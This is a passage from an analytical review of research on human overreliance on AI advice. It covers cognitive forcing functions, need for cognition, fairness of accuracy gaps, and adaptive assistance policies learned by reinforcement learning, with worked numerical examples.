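| 80% | 90%, 90% | 40%, 16% | 24 points | 72%, 72% | 0 points |
| 80% | 90%, 50% | 40%, 16% | 24 points | 72%, 40% | 32 points |

In the top row, low-NFC users check 70 points more often and high-NFC users only 40. But each extra check by a low-NFC user is half as likely to find an error, so low-NFC users gain 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 points, while high-NFC users gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 32.

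In the middle row, both groups are equally good at finding errors and differ only in how often they look. Forcing makes them look equally often, which closes the gap. Whether forcing widens the gap therefore depends heavily on whether the groups differ in motivation or in skill.

Forcing widens the gap only if the difference in skill is large enough. With these checking rates, the gap grows only if low-NFC users find less than about 46% of the errors they check for (0.32/0.70). If they find 50%, it shrinks from 30 points to 27. The strength of the forcing matters too. If low-NFC users find 40% and forcing raises everyone's checking to only 70%, the gap shrinks from 32 points to 28. It grows only when checking passes 80%. In this example, mild forcing would make the groups more equal than strict forcing would, but both groups would catch fewer errors than under strict forcing.

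Equal skill does not guarantee a smaller gap either. In the bottom row, both groups find 80% of errors, but many low-NFC users click through the forcing step without looking, so their checking rises only to 50%. The gap then grows from 24 points to 32. Forcing closes a gap in motivation only if it gets unmotivated people to check. Some doctors and students seemed to click through O'Sullivan and Schofield's on-screen checklist, which suggests that this is a real concern.

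### Do people low in NFC find fewer errors?

General intelligence probably creates only a small difference in finding rates. Schweitzer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.19 between NFC and fluid intelligence. If NFC scores are normally distributed, the high and low halves of a sample differ by about 1.6 standard deviations in NFC, and so by about 1.6 × 0.19 = 0.3 standard deviations in fluid intelligence. If finding errors depended only on fluid intelligence and the high half found 80% of them, the low half would find about 70%. With the checking rates above, forcing would then shrink the gap from 26 points to 9.

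The meal experiment points to a larger difference. When the AI was wrong and participants in the forcing designs chose something other than the ingredient it suggested, high-NFC participants were right about 66% of the time (29/44) and low-NFC participants 40% (26/65). These rates come from Buçinca and colleagues' averages. They are not quite finding rates, because they leave out people who checked the AI's answer and wrongly accepted it.

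The 40% may reflect lower skill, but inattention alone could also produce the difference. The earlier model, in which low-NFC participants answered many questions at random, predicts a rate of about 34%. A designer who mistook inattention for a lack of skill might add lessons on carbohydrates when users only needed a reason to pay attention.

The two parts of the model also do not correspond exactly to motivation and skill. Someone who enjoys thinking may check more thoroughly as well as more often. A low-NFC user might glance at an answer for two seconds and miss an error they could have found in thirty, so their low finding rate would be partly due to motivation.

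Researchers could separate the two by telling participants which AI answers are wrong and asking them to find and correct the errors. Nobody would have to decide whether to check, so any remaining difference between the groups would come from skill or persistence. Paying for each correction would help distinguish skill from persistence. Meyer and colleagues did something similar with people's own mistakes on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and participants corrected fewer than a quarter of them. If AI errors are as hard to correct, forcing people to check will do little for many users, whatever their NFC.

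### What the extra checks cost

Most of the time spent checking goes to answers that are right. Suppose an AI makes 25 errors in 100 decisions, and users find errors in the answers they check at the original rates of 80% for high-NFC users and 40% for low-NFC users. Forcing then makes high-NFC users check 40 more answers and catch 8 more errors. Low-NFC users, who like this kind of work least, check 70 more answers and catch 7 more errors.

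A more accurate AI makes each extra catch more expensive. If it makes only 2 errors in 100 decisions, the number of extra checks stays the same but there is much less to find:

| Users | AI errors per 100 | Extra checks | Extra errors caught | Extra checks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High NFC, find 80% | 25 | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Low NFC, find 40% | 25 | 70 | 7 | 10 |
| High NFC, find 80% | 2 | 40 | 0.64 | 62.5 |
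| Low NFC, find 40% | 2 | 70 | 0.56 | 125 |

The last column equals 1 / (AI error rate × finding rate), so it does not depend on how often people checked before. If a check takes 30 seconds, a low-NFC user spends 5 minutes checking for each additional error caught with the less accurate AI and more than an hour with the more accurate one. An hour may be reasonable for catching a wrong drug dose, but it is far too long for catching a wrong film recommendation.

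Checking can also do harm, because people sometimes reject right answers. With 25 errors per 100, about 52 of the low-NFC users' 70 extra checks fall on right answers. If they wrongly rejected more than 13% of those, they would lose more right answers than the 7 they gained. With 2 errors per 100, almost 69 of the 70 checks fall on right answers, and wrongly rejecting more than 0.8% of them would outweigh the benefit. For high-NFC users, the limits are about 27% and 1.6%. These limits assume that people always correct the errors they find and that all mistakes are equally bad. In practice, missing an error may be much worse than rejecting good advice.

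Such losses may have occurred in the meal experiment, where participants seem to have done about 5 points worse with forcing when the AI was right. Forcing is easiest to justify when the AI is often wrong, its errors are serious and users can recognise them. As AI systems become more accurate, forcing everyone to check everything becomes harder to justify, first for people who are poor at finding errors.

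### Is a wider gap unfair?

In the example where the gap grows from 32 to 36 points, the forcing function raises the share of errors that low-NFC users catch from 8% to 36%. Withholding it to keep the gap small would make them worse off. Philosophers use "levelling down" to mean making some people worse off for the sake of equality when nobody gains. Levelling down is hard to defend here, particularly when mistakes harm patients or customers who care about accuracy and not about how the person serving them compares with colleagues.

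People's relative position can matter, however. If two colleagues are competing for a promotion, one may become more accurate and still lose to the other, who improved more. This is a reason to look for something better than forcing, but it does not make the original interface preferable for low-NFC users whose mistakes also lose them money, marks or their job.

Forcing should be compared with other designs as well as with doing nothing. A design that raised both groups by 20 points would benefit them equally, but high-NFC users would catch 60% of errors and low-NFC users 28%, both lower than with forcing. The choice is harder if another design lets high-NFC users catch 60% and low-NFC users 43%. If the groups are the same size, users catch 51.5% of errors on average with this design, against 54% with forcing, but it does more for the group that needs more help. Someone who gives priority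 to the worst-off would choose it, and someone who wants the fewest mistakes overall would choose forcing.

Education has the same dilemma. *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing* (2005) argues that many programmes for disadvantaged young people widen existing gaps when schools offer them to all students. It treats whether this is acceptable as a political and moral question as well as an economic one, since a country may also want to raise the achievement of its top students. Even when experiments measure how much each group gains, people still have to judge how much extra weight to give the worse-off group.

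#### Absolute and relative gaps

Even the claim that the gap grew depends on how we measure it. The same invented results give different answers:

| Measure | Before | With forcing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in errors caught | 40% − 8% = 32 points | 72% − 36% = 36 points | wider |
| High-NFC catches ÷ low-NFC catches | 40/8 = 5.0 | 72/36 = 2.0 | narrower |
| Low-NFC misses ÷ high-NFC misses | 92/60 = 1.5 | 64/28 = 2.3 | wider |

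A company could truthfully advertise that its tool reduced high-NFC users' advantage from fivefold to twofold, even though low-NFC users now miss more than twice as many errors as high-NFC users. Researchers can prevent this confusion by publishing all four rates.

The absolute difference is the most useful single measure because it converts directly into mistakes. If the AI makes 25 errors per 100 decisions, widening the gap by 4 percentage points adds one mistake per 100 decisions to the difference between the two groups. If it makes 2 errors per 100, the same widening adds one mistake per 1,250 decisions. A ratio doesn't show this because it stays the same however rarely the AI fails. Ratios can still show whether one group bears most of the remaining harm.

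#### Whether low NFC is a disadvantage

Public-health researchers usually worry about gaps between rich and poor, and few people would dispute that poverty is a disadvantage. Low need for cognition is less obviously a disadvantage. Someone who dislikes hard thinking and decides not to check an AI's answer saves effort but runs a higher risk of error. If they understand that risk and bear the consequences themselves, it is not clear that anyone owes them a remedy.

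Buçinca and colleagues treat NFC as a form of privilege. They cite earlier research in which high-NFC people were more likely to adopt productivity features in complex software and to choose methods that saved manual work but required more thought. People don't freely choose their personality, and if software keeps rewarding those who enjoy thinking, small advantages could add up over a career. People with more education also tend to score higher on NFC, so a gap between high- and low-NFC users may partly reproduce an existing social gap.

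The argument for redress is strongest when low-NFC users lack skill. If they can find only 40% of errors, they will stay behind however willing they are to check, and a tool that makes them check everything demands extra effort from them for a benefit that goes disproportionately to others. Users who could find 80% but prefer not to look can close the gap whenever it matters enough to them. The argument is also stronger when an employer imposes the tool, because workers then cannot decide whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

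#### Users who give up on the tool

Forcing functions help only people who keep using the tool. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may reduce the number of users because people find these tools less usable. In their experiment, participants found the right ingredient 14 percentage points less often without AI than with the simple designs, and only 1 point more often with forcing than with the simple designs. If forcing made more than about 7% of users abandon the tool, average accuracy would fall below that of the simple designs (the 1-point gain from forcing ÷ the 15-point gap between forcing and no AI). The true threshold may be even lower, since the 1-point gain was not statistically significant.

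In the meal experiment, only the high-NFC half liked forcing significantly less than the simple designs, which suggests that high-NFC users would be the first to stop using the AI. The gap might then narrow, but only because they had lost the AI's help, which is levelling down again. If low-NFC users stopped first, the gap would widen. Ratings from paid participants after a 15-minute study are a poor guide to who would still tolerate a 30-second wait after six months at work.

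Users would be right to abandon an AI that failed often enough, since people in the meal experiment did better without the AI than with forcing when it was wrong. If employers make the tool compulsory, users who would have left may click through every prompt without checking, losing time without catching any more errors. Forcing a check only when it is likely to find an error would reduce both abandonment and clicking through, provided the software can predict when that is.

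## Fitting the assistance to the user

Software that forces a check only when the check is likely to find an error has to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong and how the particular user will treat its answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which kind of help to give each user on each question. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier preprint reporting the same experiments, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

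### Learning from recorded decisions

Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. For example, pilates and yoga are better than running and rope skipping for someone who wants to become more flexible. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the worse set and gave a true but unhelpful reason, such as "running gets the person exercising as intensely as they can".

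Before each question, the system knew five things:

| What the system knew | Possible values |
|---|---|
| The user's need for cognition (NFC), from four questionnaire items | low or high, split at the median |
| What the right choice depended on | intensity, goal, safety or medical condition |
| Whether the AI's recommendation was correct | yes or no |
| The user's record so far on questions of this type | below or above 60% |
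| The user's score on three opening questions without help | below or above 50% |

These combine into 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 situations. In each, the system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. A policy is a rule that assigns one of these four options to every situation.

To learn a policy, the system needs a measure of success, called the reward:

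reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × learning

Accuracy is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise. Learning is 1 if the user later answers a question of the same type correctly without help. The policy optimizes only accuracy when λ is 0 and only learning when λ is 1.

The researchers first recorded 142 people answering 24 questions each with help chosen largely at random. They then used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score, Q, for each pairing of a situation with a kind of help. The program goes through the recorded decisions repeatedly and adjusts the scores:

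new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The accuracy policy used a γ of 0, which ignores later rewards. If a pairing has a score of 0.50 and α is 0.1, a correct answer raises the score to 0.55 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.45. After many passes the score settles near the share of correct answers, so the accuracy policy in effect picks the help that had the highest share of correct answers in each situation. The learning policy used a γ of 0.99, which gives later rewards almost full weight.

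The 3,408 decisions (142 × 24) were spread over 256 pairings (64 × 4), or about 13 per pairing, and the AI was wrong in only about 7 of those. With so little data, some of the policy's choices probably reflect chance.

The accuracy policy mostly showed a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and often gave no help when it was wrong. For low-NFC users, it also chose the button in some situations where the AI was wrong. This may be because low-NFC participants in the recordings pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high-NFC participants, so giving them a button was not very different from giving no help. In Shaw and Nave's study, by contrast, high-NFC people opened the chatbot less than low-NFC people did. The difference may have arisen because pressing the button in the exercise task gave people more to read, while asking the chatbot could save them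 from solving the problem.

To check whether NFC shaped the policies, the researchers shuffled the low- and high-NFC labels among participants 1,000 times and learned new policies each time. The learning policies for the real groups differed more than those for shuffled groups usually did (p = .002), and explanations alone were more common for low-NFC users. The accuracy policies did not differ significantly (p = .10).

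### What the policies achieved

Two experiments then tested the policies on new participants. The AI was right on 15 of 21 questions in the first and 11 of 15 in the second.

| Comparison | Experiment | Low NFC | High NFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help: accuracy policy against constant recommendations and explanations | 1 (316 people) | better (p = .01) | better (p = .0003) |
| | 2 (964 people) | better | better |
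| Accuracy with help: accuracy policy against learning policy | 1 | no significant difference | better (p < .0001) |
| | 2 | better | better |
| Later accuracy without help: learning policy against accuracy policy | 1 | better (p = .02) | no significant difference |
| | 2 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

In the second experiment, the accuracy policy also did better in both NFC groups than a random mix of help or explanations given every time without recommendations. Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where the team did the work, says the method improved performance more than any other type of AI support in use today. But the experiments compared it with only a few alternatives, and the researchers gave the policy information that no real system has about whether each recommendation was correct.

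Knowing when the AI is wrong is a large advantage. With only two options, a program that knows this also knows the right answer and could display it. The accuracy policy could only withhold help. Even so, users who followed every correct recommendation and got 59% of the other questions right (the rate for high-NFC participants without help) would score 0.714 + 0.286 × 0.59 = 88%. High-NFC participants with this policy scored 75% in the first experiment.

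Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that their simplification is unrealistic. A real system would have to rely on an estimate of the AI's uncertainty. Suppose a warning signal flags 60% of the AI's errors and 20% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 71.4% of the time, the system would withhold about 17 wrong recommendations and 14 correct ones in every 100 questions.

They also report that people with the accuracy policy outperformed the AI working alone, among high-NFC participants in the first experiment (75% against 71.4%, p = .006) and low-NFC participants in the second (77% against 73%, p = .01). But the published standard errors are 3 percentage points, so each lead is only slightly larger than its standard error. The test in the first experiment has 171 degrees of freedom for a group of roughly 55 people, so it apparently counted each person about three times.

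The experiments do not show that fitting the help to need for cognition (NFC) improved accuracy. Testing this would require giving some participants a policy that ignored NFC, or the policy meant for the other group. Since the accuracy policies for the two groups were similar, most of the gain probably came from withholding the AI's errors.

### Engaged users who still accept errors

The reinforcement-learning experiments also suggest that lack of engagement isn't the only cause of overreliance. In the second experiment, low-NFC participants who saw explanations without recommendations learned more than those who saw both (p = .04), which is a sign that they engaged with the explanations. Yet they also accepted more of the AI's errors than the group that saw both (p = .04).

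Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people can think about a misleading explanation and still find it plausible. A participant who reads that running allows the highest intensity learns something true about running, but may then choose it for a person who wanted flexibility. The researchers also point out that participants may have read praise for one exercise as a recommendation. Both p-values are close to the significance threshold, and participants with a high need for cognition did not show the same combination of results.

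Across participants in the first experiment, overreliance and learning were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.008, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.12). But each person's learning score came from only six questions and their overreliance score from at most six wrong recommendations, so noise in both could hide a modest relationship.

### Fitting by questionnaire or by behaviour

A system can also observe how users respond to wrong advice instead of asking whether they enjoy thinking. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) reused the puzzles about sick aliens and added probe questions with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. They called the half of participants who accepted more of these recommendations "overreliers".

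In the first experiment, with 147 people, two probe questions identified overreliers with 92% accuracy. Reaching the second probe took about six minutes. Adding need for cognition, response times and other measures did not improve accuracy. Probes on easy puzzles worked better than those on hard ones, presumably because even careful people sometimes accept bad advice on hard puzzles.

The 92% figure is probably too high. The paper's introduction describes it as how well the probes predicted behaviour on later questions, but the methods section defines overreliers by their behaviour in the first ten minutes, which included the probes, so the predictor and the outcome partly overlapped. If the figure refers to the best type of probe, as seems likely, it is also based on only about 37 people, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 97%. In the team's earlier alien experiment, only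 about seven in ten participants were in the same half of the overreliance ranking in both the first and last ten minutes.

Even getting seven in ten right is much better than the NFC questionnaire would do. Overreliers had lower NFC in the first experiment (p = .038), but the difference was not significant in the second, which had 526 participants (p = .13). The paper reports coefficients of −0.41 and −0.12, but those p-values correspond to correlations of about −0.17 and −0.07. At those correlations, sorting people at the median NFC score would put about 57% of them in the right group in the first experiment and 53% in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

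Actively open-minded thinking predicted overreliance better. In the second experiment, participants who overrelied on AI scored lower on it (p < .001). This fits the reversed reading of Ghosh and colleagues' results, that open-minded thinkers judge AI output more accurately.

That second experiment tested whether fitting the help to behaviour improved decisions. After two probes, some participants got the policy designed for their group. For overreliers, this policy showed the AI's advice at once when the advice was correct or nearly correct and hid it when it was wrong. The other group saw advice on every puzzle, but had to answer first on easy puzzles where the AI was confident. The remaining participants got the policy meant for the opposite group, constant advice or a random mix. The table shows how many points above or below the AI's own score each group averaged:

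| Policy | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for the user's group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Designed for the opposite group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always shown at once | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the policy fitted to them than with any alternative. The others did about equally well with all four policies, and the differences between policies were not significant across the whole sample (p = .11). Fitting the help reduced the gap between the groups from 12 points with constant advice to 2. Overreliers gained 6 points, but the others scored 4 points lower. That drop may be due to chance, or fitting the help may have narrowed the gap partly by making the others do worse.

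The same table suggests that the system might not need to classify users. The degrees of freedom imply about 226 overreliers and 272 others. If everyone had received the overreliers' policy, the average would have been about (226 × 3 + 272 × 8) / 498 = 5.7 points above the AI, compared with 4.1 for the fitted policies. In the smaller first experiment, however, careful users scored 3 points lower with the overreliers' policy than with their own. Neither difference is reliable, but personalisation has yet to show an advantage over hiding advice that is likely to be wrong.

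This comparison has the same weakness as the reinforcement-learning study, because the system again had information about when the AI's advice was wrong. Hiding most of the AI's errors could also leave users less prepared for those the system misses. In the earlier alien experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, people without time pressure relied more heavily on advice when it appeared on only some puzzles.

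Other systems learn about users as they work. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes one that learns when to offer each person help from a language model. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes one that adapts to changes in a user's trust, and reports that inserting pauses in response to these changes reduced overreliance. It uses a measure close to the strict definition of overreliance, while the alien experiments use the simple one, so the same person could count as overreliant under one measure but not the other. Raees and Papangelis describe such measures as still fragmented. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used novices, so a cut-off from this research may not suit professionals.

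### Cheaper checks and better rewards

Designers can also try to make checking worthwhile for people who don't enjoy it. Suppose avoiding an error is worth $2 to a user, the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and a check finds 80% of errors. Each check is then worth 0.25 × 0.8 × $2 = $0.40. If a keen thinker would pay 10 cents to avoid a minute of effort and a reluctant one would pay 40 cents, the keen thinker will spend up to four minutes on a check and the reluctant one up to one minute.

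With these invented figures, both thinkers make a 30-second check, but only the keen thinker makes a two-minute one. Raising the value of avoiding an error to $5 makes a check worth $1.00, and the reluctant thinker will then spend up to two and a half minutes on it. Shorter checks and larger rewards can both make up for lower motivation without forcing anyone to check, but neither helps people who can't recognise the error when they look.

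The alien puzzles provide good evidence that people catch more errors when they are easy to see. Participants could spot a useless medicine by checking it against the rules, but to reject a second-best one, they also had to work through the alternatives. In Swaroop and colleagues' first personalisation experiment, participants outside the overrelier group accepted 22% of the useless medicines and 58% of the second-best ones.

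The software chose at random which kind of error to show, so differences between users cannot explain the gap. But a second-best medicine is also a less serious mistake, so people may have had less reason to look for a better one. The figures also leave out overreliers, who most need help. The experiment therefore supports making errors visible and checking easy, but it does not show that reluctant thinkers benefit as much as others.

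An explanation makes an AI's answer easier to check only if it addresses what could be wrong with it. Links to each case would have helped the lawyers who filed invented citations, because a missing case is obvious. A fluent summary of each case would have given them more to read but nothing to check it against. Similarly, in the exercise experiments, the AI's explanation for a wrong choice was true but omitted the consideration that mattered.

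The difficulty of a decision also limits how much explanations help. The title of a 2024 paper by Zelun Tony Zhang and others, which Swaroop and colleagues cite, reports that explanations reduced overreliance on AI in easy decisions but not in hard ones. For hard decisions, users may need knowledge or a second opinion more than a faster way to check the AI's answer.

Shaw and Nave's findings directly support using rewards, since incentives and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong answers. An employer could reward corrected errors as well as speed. A bonus for every rejected suggestion would be a mistake, because people could earn it by rejecting good advice.

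### Problems with profiling users

The experiment with mismatched policies shows what happens when a system misclassifies people. Overreliers who got the careful users' policy scored 6 points lower than those who got their own. Careful users who got the overreliers' policy showed no measurable loss, answered about 11 seconds faster per puzzle and rated the AI as more helpful. When a system is unsure how to classify someone, these results favour treating that person as an overrelier, at least when that means hiding doubtful advice. Neither policy made people wait or answer extra questions, so the results don't justify imposing those measures on everyone.

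A median split also labels half of any group as overreliers, however careful its members are. A hospital that used one would classify half its doctors as needing stricter treatment, even if none of them had accepted a wrong diagnosis. The NFC split in the reinforcement-learning study works in much the same way.

A user's classification may also become outdated. In the second personalisation experiment, careful users with the policy designed for them accepted 41% of the wrong medicines, compared with 18% for careful users with a random mix of help. The policy seems to have made some of them less careful. Changes in working conditions may also affect whether the classification stays accurate. In the first of the earlier alien experiments, participants' behaviour in an opening shift with a timer predicted their later overreliance (p = .006), but behaviour in an opening shift without one did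 not (p = .64). These analyses included 59 and 41 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to keep updating the classification.

None of these experiments tested whether people would change their answers to get the help they wanted. Participants had no reason to, because they did not know the two were linked. At work, someone who learned that agreeing with "I prefer complex to simple problems" led to fewer interruptions could easily agree with it. Responses to probes are harder to fake as long as users cannot recognise the probes, but Swaroop and colleagues note that doctors would know if a patient was not real. Using real cases would mean deliberately giving a doctor wrong advice about an actual patient.

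Researchers in this area have also made arguments about consent without testing them in experiments. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, not their managers, should set the system's goals and decide which personal characteristics it may use. They warn that employers could use information about workers' skill or motivation to treat them unfairly. Because NFC scores tend to rise with education, sorting workers by NFC would also partly sort them by schooling.

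Treating users differently can also harm the people it is meant to help. The learning policy gave low-NFC users explanations without recommendations more often, and in the second experiment low-NFC users who always got this help accepted more of the AI's errors. An employer who adopted the policy to train staff could therefore increase mistakes among workers classified as low-NFC. Those workers would be unlikely to notice, because they would not see the help their colleagues received.
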